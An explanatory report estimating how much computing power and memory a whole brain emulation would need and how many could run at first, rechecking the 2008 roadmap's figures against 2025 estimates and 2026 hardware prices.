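# How many brain emulations could be run when emulation first becomes possible

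## What does it mean to count emulations, and what must exist first?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which researchers would scan one particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves as that brain would. Later estimates still build on the roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed an Oxford workshop with neuroscientists, brain-scanning specialists and computing experts. Nobody has yet emulated any animal convincingly. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 nerve cells and a wiring diagram that dates from 1986, but computer models of it still move in limited and often inaccurate ways, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025).

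The number of emulations matters because, once one working copy exists, each further copy needs only hardware to run on. In the early essay *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) expected fast and cheap replication to follow the first "uploads", an older word for emulations. How fast is less clear. If computers had only just become good enough, the first emulation might fill an entire data centre, and a second would have to wait for more funding. If computers had been good enough for thirty years while scanning or neuroscience lagged behind, millions of copies could run as soon as people made their machines available. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to assign probabilities to cases like these, and he thinks a dramatic economic shift is likely if many emulations can run from the start.

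### Emulation and simulation

Neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, do most of the brain's signalling. One neuron acts on another at a synapse, a junction with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives a count of 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses for a human brain. Its author worked out many of the memo's numbers with the language model Claude. Experience changes the synapses, so much of what distinguishes one person from another is probably in the wiring.

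A simulation of a brain reproduces its outward results by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference formally for a system with a state *x*, a rule *f* that turns the present state and the inputs into the next state, and a rule *g* that turns the state into outputs. A second system simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if its updating rule is also *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states.

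The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

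A strict reading of the formal definition would exclude brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between two copies grow until the copies do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard that requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The emulation will still diverge from the original, but only into behaviour that the original might have shown anyway.

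According to one hypothesis, modellers could emulate a brain without a finished science of the mind. They would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but they would not need to know why the whole arrangement produces thought. In an interview by Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson makes the same point with old computer programs, which an emulator lets a new machine run even if nobody remembers how they work. The same reasoning applies to the rhythms that neurons fall into together, which may or may not matter for perception. If these rhythms arise from the properties of cells and connections, a correct model of the cells and connections will produce them, even if the modellers weren't looking for them.

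The roadmap acknowledges that the hypothesis has limits. Choosing which details to record takes a good deal of low-level neuroscience, and noticing when the model has gone wrong takes knowledge of normal brain activity. More seriously, the approach needs scale separation, meaning that large-scale behaviour does not depend on every detail at smaller scales. Lasers have this property, since a model of the light as a whole predicts their behaviour without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains lack scale separation at every level, emulation is infeasible and the number of possible emulations is zero. If they have it, the scale at which the separation occurs determines how much detail a model must include, and hence how much hardware each emulation needs.

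The count also depends on what qualifies as an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that resembles a particular person's brain more than any other brain and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. This report counts only the second as a whole brain emulation, and existing models of human size fall well short of it. Schons describes one from Fudan University in China, with 86 billion simplified neurons, whose builders took its connections from a magnetic resonance scan. Such scans blur together tens of thousands of neurons in every cubic millimetre. Most current models also hold their synapses fixed over the long term. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a model of a person's brain with fixed synapses might act plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could form no new memories.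 Counting such models as emulations would overstate how many could be run.

### The three capabilities

Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a working model, and running the model on a powerful enough computer.

Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into pieces or very thin slices, and image every part at a resolution of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Laboratories have done this for small samples and small animals. Scanning a human brain would require doing the same for more than a litre of tissue while losing very few slices.

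To turn the resulting images into a running emulation, software has to trace each neuron through them, find its synapses and identify its type. The emulation also needs equations for how such a cell behaves and numbers to put into them. Electron microscopes show shapes very well but show hardly any chemistry, so two synapses that look alike may work differently. The memo compares a scan to the list of an artificial neural network's learned weights, and this second capability to knowing what the network does with them, since each is useless without the other.

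The computers must do arithmetic quickly, hold the whole model in memory, and pass signals between thousands of processors fast enough that no part of the emulated brain runs ahead of the rest.

Other writers divide the required capabilities a little differently. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson's later list consists of cheap fast computers, cheap fast scanners and good models of brain cells, which is close to the 2008 version. Zanichelli and colleagues list the recording of living brains separately, because a wiring diagram alone leaves too many of the model's numbers undetermined. For counting emulations, recording fits best under the second capability because it shows how the parts behave.

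Emulation needs all three, so the last to arrive sets the date. Sandberg's 2014 model draws dates for sufficient affordable computing, scanning and neuroscience, and takes the latest as the earliest date for emulation. The order also affects how many emulations could be run, because if computing is ready first, computers keep improving while the other two catch up. The 2008 roadmap's middle estimate was that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 5.6 years. If that pace held, and a project could afford the hardware for one emulation twenty years before anyone could scan and model a brain, the same money would buy the hardware for about 3,700 emulations on the day of the first success. With a five-year delay, it would buy enough for about eight. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the pace of improvement is open to dispute.

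A hardware overhang is computing power that already exists when emulation first works, beyond what one emulation needs. This is a serious possibility whatever one thinks of particular dates. Computing and brain scanning have such different sources of support that there is no particular reason to expect them to be ready at the same time. Demand from games, business and science funds better computers, and would do so even without any interest in brain emulation. Hardly anyone pays for whole-brain scanning, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

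### The formula and its terms

The basic calculation is a division:

**number of emulations = hardware stock × share available ÷ hardware per real-time emulation**

The hardware stock is all the relevant computing equipment in existence. The share available is the fraction that its owners would give to emulations. The stock and the requirement must be measured in the same unit, and there are several to choose from.

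FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers a machine completes each second. Memory, measured in bytes, is the space where the machine keeps the numbers it is working on. A convenient unit for current hardware is the H100, a processor Nvidia sells for AI work, which has 80 billion bytes of fast memory and runs at about 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips with the same AI computing performance as one H100.

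A total in H100-equivalents is only a rough guide to how many brains the chips could hold, because the unit measures AI performance. That performance depends heavily on special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers. According to the memo, brain models cannot use these circuits because their connections are sparse and irregular. A newer chip that counts as three H100s for AI also might not have three times the memory.

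"Real time" means that one second of the emulation's life takes one second by the clock. A count of emulations would mean little without a stated speed, since a slow enough computer can run almost anything that fits in its memory. The Fudan model used 14,012 graphics processors and took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of activity, 120 times slower than real time. Slowing emulations down lets the same hardware run more of them only if there is memory to spare. Sandberg assumes that slower emulations need proportionally less computing power, but as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, an emulation at half speed still needs nearly the same memory, because the contents of the brain must be stored at any speed.

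The formula leaves out the simulated body and surroundings that an emulation would need in order to see, hear and act. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s. That is under a thousandth of the 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s they give for a fairly simple model of the brain, so leaving it out makes little difference.

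None of the three terms is known well, but some are much more uncertain than others. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, did an early version of the calculation for AI systems as efficient as the human brain. Her two figures for the world's hardware, 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, differ by less than a factor of ten, while the published estimates for one brain ranged from 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, with a median of 10<sup>18</sup>. Dividing the lower hardware figure by the smallest brain estimate gives nearly seven million brains, and dividing it by the median gives 200. At the largest estimate, one brain would need 50,000 times the lower hardware figure.

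The 2008 roadmap gives a still wider range, from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10<sup>43</sup> for one that follows individual molecules, though few people expect molecular detail to be necessary. An error of a few powers of ten in the computing power needed per emulation would change the answer more than any plausible error in the count of the world's chips. The effect of the share of chips available falls between the two, since using all of them instead of one per cent raises the answer a hundredfold.

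### One project, a million dollars, or all the world's chips

The number of emulations that could run at first can mean any of three quantities: the number a single project can afford, the number a million dollars of computing will run, or the number all the world's chips could run if nobody used them for anything else. Sandberg calls the second quantity overshoot when he measures it at the moment emulation arrives. He chose a million dollars because an emulation at about that price would begin to compete economically with a human being.

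The same assumption about hardware gives very different answers to each question. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a central figure of 20,000 H100-equivalents per emulation. At a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, one emulation costs $40,000 an hour, so a million dollars runs it for 25 hours. A billion dollars, the largest budget in Sandberg's model, runs about three emulations for a year. The memo also uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 emulations at once, or 20 if one per cent of that hardware went to emulation.

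(Sandberg's measure is about buying machines outright, so it would not give the same number as a day's rental.)

People can seem to disagree about the number of emulations when they are only counting different things. When computing power is the last requirement to arrive, the first project can by definition barely pay for one emulation, but the world's computers may be able to hold many more. If the project owns a thousandth of the suitable chips, the hardware for another 999 copies already exists and is doing other work. Whether those copies run depends on whether someone will pay the chips' owners more than they could earn from other uses.

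## What did the 2008 roadmap say one brain would cost to run?

The computing power needed to run a brain depends on how detailed the model has to be. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels of detail that John Fiala had introduced at the Oxford workshop in May 2007. Level 1 is the least detailed. From level 4 onwards, each level keeps nearly everything in the previous one and adds more.

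| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as modules, wired in the pattern common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their pulses and the changing state of their synapses |
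| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels (the pores that let charge through the cell's membrane) |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins are joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell they sit |
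| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Also the position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Levels that need less computing require more knowledge of how the brain works. A model at level 1 or 2 would run on very little hardware, but its builders would have to know what each part of the brain computes, which nobody knows. At level 10, the builders would need to know little more than basic mechanics, which physicists understand well, but they would need a computer far more powerful than any in prospect.

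### Which level is enough?

A level of detail is fine enough if scale separation holds there, meaning that the model can ignore everything below it. Ordinary computers have this property. An emulator of an old computer copies its bits and ignores the electric currents that carried them, because the currents affect the program only through the bits. If scale separation holds at the synapse, a short rule for how strongly each signal passes can replace the chemistry inside. If it holds only at a finer level, a model without the chemistry will diverge from anything the brain would have done, because it leaves out processes that affected the brain's behavior.

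Sandberg and Bostrom thought a cut-off might occur at the synapse, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They thought it less likely that whole columns of cortical cells could stand in for the neurons in them, and they cite a finding that shows why. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This counts against levels that average over many neurons, but not against level 4, which follows every neuron.

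The direct way to find the cut-off is to model the same small piece of tissue at several levels and see how much detail can be removed before the behaviour differs from that of the finest model. Researchers did this only occasionally in 2008, so the workshop relied on an informal poll. The consensus was that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that elements of level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least initially, but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5. The report thanks only thirteen workshop participants by name, so this is the judgement of a small group with an interest in the subject.

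The spread reflected arguments for both finer and coarser models. Fiala thought a model needed at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and probably level 6 or finer to get the contributions of ion channels and chemical messengers right. A neuron's branches can also do some computing of their own, which a model that treats the cell as a single point would miss. But a coarser model of synapses might be enough. About 200 chemicals help change the strength of synapses, but many of them may duplicate a few core functions for robustness, in which case a handful of numbers per synapse could replace them.

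The first emulation may have to run at a finer level of detail than later ones, because its builders won't yet know what they can safely leave out. By the roadmap's estimates, a level 6 model needs ten million times the computing power of a level 4 model, so finding a valid simplification could sharply increase the number of copies that the same hardware can run.

### Redoing the multiplication

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things to update by the arithmetic operations per update and the updates per second. The table gives their inputs, their printed totals, and the totals those inputs actually produce. A terabyte is 10<sup>12</sup> bytes.

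| Level | Things to update | Operations each | Updates per second | FLOP/s, printed | FLOP/s, recalculated | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10<sup>13</sup> connections | 1 | 10<sup>2</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 50 |
| 4 | 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 10 | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> | 8,000 |
| 5 | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments with 10 variables each | 10<sup>3</sup> per millisecond per compartment | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10,000 |
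| 6 | 10<sup>16</sup> compartments × 10<sup>2</sup> chemicals | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| 7 | 10<sup>16</sup> compartments × 10<sup>3</sup> chemicals | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>7</sup> |
| 8 | 10<sup>16</sup> compartments × 10<sup>3</sup> proteins × 10 states | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> |

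The memory column is sound. At level 4, for instance, each connection takes eight bytes, four to record which neuron it leads to and four for its state, so 10<sup>15</sup> connections take 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or 8,000 terabytes.

The roadmap's processing total for level 4 is 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, but its inputs imply a total ten times larger. Performing ten operations on each of 10<sup>15</sup> connections a thousand times a second takes 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The roadmap's total would follow from one operation per connection, or from ten operations on a tenth as many connections. That smaller number of connections is close to the more recent count of 170 trillion synapses, which gives 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, so the roadmap's total may be about right despite the mismatch with its inputs.

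At level 5 the model divides every neuron into compartments, short pieces of cell each with a single voltage, with roughly one compartment per synapse. The estimate of computation per compartment comes from a comparison by Izhikevich, who put the standard equations for a nerve impulse at 1,200 operations per millisecond of simulated time, including all the smaller time steps within the millisecond. That is 1.2 million operations per second, so 10<sup>15</sup> compartments need about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The roadmap's printed figure of 10<sup>22</sup> appears to treat the 1,200 operations as the number needed for a single time step, of which there are 10,000 per second.

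An appendix to the same report lists nearly the same model, with 10<sup>11</sup> neurons of 10<sup>4</sup> compartments each, at 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. This figure leaves out the "per millisecond", and restoring it gives 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The memory entry in that row, 1.12 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits, seems to count the neurons twice. Fourteen bytes for each of 10<sup>15</sup> compartments is 1.12 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits, or 14,000 terabytes, which agrees well with the main table.

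The multiplication for level 6 is correct, but its inputs are odd. The number of compartments rises from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> without explanation, and updating each of the hundred chemicals in a compartment now takes as much computation as updating the whole compartment did before. The model also recalculates every concentration ten thousand times a second, though many chemical processes in neurons are far slower. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves note that gene activity, which enters at level 7, changes over minutes to hours and could be simulated in longer time steps. The totals from level 6 onwards are therefore probably too high for a competently written program, perhaps by a large factor.

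Earlier simulations offer a rough check on the roadmap's figures for levels 4 and 5. In 2007, Frye and colleagues modelled 8 million simple spiking neurons with 50 billion synapses on 4,096 Blue Gene processors, running ten times slower than real time. Those processors had a peak speed of about 11 trillion FLOP/s, going by another entry in the roadmap's list of simulations. Scaling up to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses at real-time speed gives around 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. In 2006, Djurfeldt and colleagues ran a more detailed model with 11 billion synapses, using 11.5 trillion FLOP/s, and needed 5,942 seconds for each simulated second. The same scaling gives 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Both results are close to the roadmap's figures for the corresponding levels, but this is only loose support, since the second model had six compartments per neuron rather than ten thousand, and peak speeds overstate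 the work a machine does.

A program might need much less computing power if most synapses are idle and it updates each one only when a signal arrives, rather than every millisecond. The roadmap includes a formula for this approach from Brette and colleagues. Suppose 10<sup>11</sup> neurons fire once a second, each through 10<sup>4</sup> synapses. The computer then handles 10<sup>15</sup> signal arrivals a second, plus 10<sup>14</sup> updates of the neurons themselves. At ten operations each, that is about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, a thousandth of the recalculated level 4 figure. The reduction is smaller if neurons fire more often, and it disappears if synapses do something between signals that the program can't work out afterwards.

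Sandberg and Bostrom knew that their inputs were debatable, but argued that exact numbers were unnecessary because a tenfold increase in complexity would delay emulation by only about five years. That is a fair argument for predicting a date, but it doesn't help estimate how many emulations a given stock of computers can run. Still, anyone looking for a figure is likely to find the roadmap's, because AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats its totals and dates for levels 4 to 6 unchanged.

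### When a million dollars would buy enough

Sandberg and Bostrom turned these requirements into dates by extending past trends in computing. For ordinary computers, arithmetic per dollar had been growing tenfold every 6.4 years. For supercomputers, they used a tenfold increase every 3.7 years. They labelled both sets of dates as the earliest years in which a $1 million machine could run one emulation in real time, but only the ordinary-computer dates match that budget.

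| Level | Ordinary computers, printed | Supercomputers, printed | Supercomputers, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

The supercomputer formula starts from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that reached about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in 2008 and cost around $100 million. At that price, a million dollars bought 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. Reaching 10<sup>18</sup> for the same money takes five tenfold improvements, or eighteen and a half years, which leads to around 2026. The printed date of 2019 instead fits a budget of $100 million, as does every other printed supercomputer date from level 5 to level 10. The error is clear from the report's advice to subtract eleven years for a billion-dollar project. That would put a level 4 machine in 2008, when a billion dollars at Roadrunner's price bought only a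 hundredth of the necessary power.

(These recalculated dates keep the printed requirements. With 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s at level 4 the supercomputer date moves to 2030, and with 10<sup>21</sup> at level 5 it moves to 2037.)

The 3.7-year rate is also a doubtful guide to how quickly computing per dollar improves. It comes from a ranking of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which doesn't record prices. Those machines got faster partly because their owners kept adding processors, which also made them more expensive. More recent data suggest a slower pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 of 2016. If the two are nine years apart, that is a tenfold gain every 5.7 years, which is closer to the roadmap's rate for ordinary computers.

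### What a million dollars buys in 2026

The forecast can now be tested against real prices. The research firm Bernstein estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin processors costs about $9.1 million at the memory prices it expects in 2027, according to 卜's Chinese-language news report *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Bernstein puts the rack's speed at 2.52 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on eight-bit numbers, a coarse format that AI software uses. A million dollars therefore buys 2.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* gives a lower price range of $5 million to $7.8 million per rack, which raises this to between 3.2 and 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Even if the million dollars went on processors alone, at Bernstein's $55,000 each, it would buy only 6.4 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

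The 2019 date was wrong. In 2026, a million dollars still buys less than 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, even counting eight-bit operations. The recalculated date of 2026 looks much better, since complete racks fall short of the target by a factor of about two to four.

However, eight-bit operations are less precise than the ones Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind, so treating the two as equal overstates what the hardware can do. Their supercomputer figures came from a benchmark that solves large systems of equations to high precision. An eight-bit number can take only 256 values, so a small change in a neuron's voltage may be lost when the program rounds the result. The high eight-bit rate also depends on the special AI circuits that suit brain models badly.

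In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, however, an H100 manages only 67 trillion FLOP/s, so 10<sup>18</sup> takes about 15,000 of them, which is within the newer estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 per emulation in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. For a million dollars to buy 15,000, each would have to cost $67, about the price of renting one for a day and a half. If an H100 instead costs half as much as a Rubin processor, a million dollars buys 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, almost exactly what the roadmap's formula for ordinary computers gives for 2026. That price is an assumption and the close match is partly luck, but the roadmap's cautious trend has held up well for general arithmetic. Whether a million-dollar level 4 machine is nearly here or about fifteen years away depends mostly on whether anyone can make a brain model run on circuits designed for AI.

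The memory forecast was less accurate. The roadmap predicted that by 2019 a million dollars would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for level 4, or about 12 cents per gigabyte. On Bernstein's figures, the fast memory attached to Rubin processors cost around $16.60 per gigabyte in June 2026, so 8,000 terabytes would cost $133 million. The comparison is a little unfair, because the roadmap extrapolated the price of ordinary memory chips. But Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed that ordinary memory was gaining capacity faster than speed. Capacity per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took 18.9 years to improve as much, so a computer that can store a brain may be unable to read through it fast enough.

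A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks*. Storing a level 4 model in that memory would take 386 racks. Those racks would have nearly a thousand times the roadmap's processing requirement, at least in eight-bit operations, so counting FLOP/s alone would badly overstate how many brains such machines could hold.

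### What the estimates leave out

Sandberg and Bostrom left the simulated body and surroundings out of their totals because these seemed to need little computing power compared with the brain. For the body, they scaled up a detailed simulation of 30 arm and shoulder muscles to the 600 or so in the human body, and got about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Vision is the largest item in the surroundings. One estimate for convincing real-time images was 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which is probably too high because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of its gaze. Sound in a small room might take 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. These additions would matter only if level 3 turned out to be enough, since the surroundings might then need about as much computing power as the brain.

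The estimate also leaves out some processes inside the brain that could raise it substantially. Glia, the brain's other main class of cells, exchange signals with neurons. If emulations have to include them in detail, memory needs would rise at least tenfold. Processing needs would rise less, because glia act over seconds. Neurons may also influence their neighbours directly through electric fields. Modelling those fields would take only about 10 terabytes of memory, but as much processing as a detailed compartment model of every cell. The roadmap rates both as "possible". It rates quantum computation in the brain, which would overturn the estimate, as very unlikely.

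Koene, who took part in the workshop, makes a more basic criticism in *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says those involved largely agree that the report was not really a roadmap, because it has no concrete plan for getting to an emulation. He argues that it concentrates on acquiring the brain's structure and doesn't explicitly address system identification, the problem of working out what rules an unknown system follows. He considers that problem fundamental to the choice of level. If he's right, the table gives costs for models that nobody yet knows how to specify, and the poll was a guess about which of them would work.

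The criticism is somewhat harsh, since Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating a model's parameters from brain images the hardest and least understood step in interpreting a scan. But they concluded that the most likely limits on emulation were computing power for real-time running and funding for large automated scanning facilities, and that neuroscience models could develop more or less as usual. They also thought that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. That depends on the faster growth rate. The recalculated supercomputer date of 2041 is before mid-century, but the ordinary-computer date of 2068 is not.

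## What do newer estimates put the cost at, and what sets it?

The 2008 roadmap used round numbers for the brain's parts and rough guesses about how much calculation each would need. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues redid the estimate with newer counts and the computing requirements of specific neuron models. They used two reference models of a brain, one that treats each neuron as a single point and one that divides it into five compartments. Both are far coarser than the roadmap's level 5, which has about ten thousand compartments per neuron. The 2025 team also differs from the roadmap in thinking that, for mammal-sized brains, memory and the connections between processors are now bigger obstacles than the speed of arithmetic.

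### The cost of neurons and synapses

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its behaviour the model includes. One of the simplest models, leaky integrate-and-fire, calculates a single voltage. Incoming signals push the voltage up, it leaks away between signals, and the neuron fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. This takes about 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of simulated time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, developed in 1952 from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre, also calculates the sodium and potassium currents through the cell's membrane. It takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, but it reproduces the shape of real nerve impulses.

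The more detailed reference model divides each neuron into five compartments and applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each. It needs 3.45 million FLOP/s per neuron, or 690 operations per millisecond for each compartment, which is well within the usual range.

The model's synapses follow the Tsodyks-Markram scheme, which tracks three variables for each synapse: how much of its chemical messenger it releases per signal, how much it has recovered since the last signal, and the current flowing into the receiving cell. With these, a synapse can weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after heavy use. Each update takes about eight operations, but the model performs 10,000 updates a second, so each synapse needs about 80,000 FLOP/s.

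| Part | Number in a human brain | FLOP/s each | FLOP/s in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 3.45 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2% |
| Synapses | 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>4</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 98% |
| Whole brain | | | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 100% |

(The costs per neuron and per synapse come from the 2025 report's data files, by way of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.)

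Synapses account for most of the computation because there are about 2,000 for every neuron. They also take up nearly all the memory. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes (2,700 terabytes). That is about a third of the roadmap's figure for level 4, which was based on six times as many synapses and half as many bytes for each.

The computing requirements of the point-neuron model are harder to determine. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron across the two models. If the low ends belong to point neurons, a human brain made of them would take 2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s and 1.3 petabytes. The arithmetic figure is probably a large underestimate, because the range it comes from seems to leave out the synapses. The top of that range is about what a five-compartment neuron needs by itself,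 and 2,000 synapses at 80,000 FLOP/s each would add another 160 million FLOP/s. The memory figure is usable, since 15 to 30 kilobytes is enough for roughly 1,000 to 2,000 synapses.

Neither model includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes by which a brain learns. Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for how faithfully a model represents plasticity runs from a completely fixed network up to one whose connections grow and disappear. Short-term plasticity alone is only one step above the bottom. The figure of 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s is therefore the computing power needed to run a brain that can't form lasting memories.

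### Arithmetic, capacity and bandwidth

Running such a model requires enough arithmetic speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth, which is how quickly data can move between the memory and the circuits that do the calculations. The memo gives the number of H100s needed to meet each requirement if the program updates every synapse at every step.

| Requirement | Amount needed | One H100 provides | H100s needed |
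|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s | 67 trillion FLOP/s | 209,000 |
| Memory capacity | 2.7 petabytes | 80 billion bytes | 34,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 27 million terabytes per second | 3 terabytes per second | 9 million |

The bandwidth figure is large because the program must read all 170 trillion synapses from memory 10,000 times a second. In each 0.1-millisecond step, an H100 can read about 300 million bytes, less than half a per cent of its memory capacity. If its memory were full of synapses, reading them all once would take about 27 milliseconds, and the emulation would run about 270 times slower than real time. Running in real time would instead require spreading the synapses over millions of chips and leaving nearly all of their memory empty.

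A program can avoid some of this traffic by reusing data already on the chip. The memo assumes a tenfold saving, which reduces the requirement to 900,000 H100s, and gives an overall range of 400,000 to 1 million. The lower end would take a saving of more than twentyfold, and it isn't clear where that would come from.

The number of emulations also depends heavily on which arithmetic rate is used. Zanichelli and colleagues compared their detailed model with Colossus, a computing cluster built by the AI company xAI, using a peak speed of about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Colossus could run seven emulations at that speed. But that peak relies on the special AI circuits. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, whose ordinary arithmetic totals 6.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, enough for just under half an emulation.

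### Updating only the synapses that receive a signal

The memo argues that better programming would reduce the requirement to between 10,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents. The steps are worth checking because Claude wrote the appendix that contains this calculation. The memo's author, who posts on LessWrong as djbinder, says that Claude wrote most of the appendices but that the ideas are the author's own.

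The calculation first adds long-term plasticity, which requires storing extra numbers for each synapse, such as a trace of recent activity on either side of it and a level of calcium, which helps trigger lasting changes. This doubles the memory to 32 bytes per synapse, or 5.4 petabytes in all, and roughly doubles the arithmetic to 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Most forms of plasticity add little arithmetic because they are slow or rare. For example, one common rule, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to which of its two neurons fired first, takes 100 operations per synapse per second, or only 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. Most of the added arithmetic is for calcium, which can rise within about a millisecond.

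The big saving comes from event-driven simulation, an approach mentioned in the roadmap, which updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Neurons in the cortex fire one to five times a second on average, so if the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, at least 99.9% of the updates happen when no signal has arrived. Between signals, the three numbers that describe a synapse decay, and a formula gives their exact values after any length of time, so waiting loses no accuracy. The update for each signal takes about 100 operations. A synapse that receives one signal a second therefore needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, or 800 times less. With three signals a second, it needs about 270 times less.

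The program's total arithmetic falls by much less than this, a factor of 44, because it can't skip the neurons, whose compartment voltages change all the time. The neurons still need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, about 95% of the new total, while the synapses need only 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

Real hardware would achieve only part of that gain. When a neuron fires, its 2,000 or so target synapses are scattered around the memory, and GPUs such as the H100 are slow at fetching scattered data. In a single-GPU benchmark by Alevi and colleagues, which the memo cites, the speedup for event-driven synapses was about a third of the speedup for synapses updated at every step. Sending signals between chips could reduce the gain by another factor of two to five, but nobody has published a test of this on tens of thousands of GPUs. The memo uses a range of 10 to 50 times for the total gain, with 25 as its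 central value, but notes that the lower end is easier to defend.

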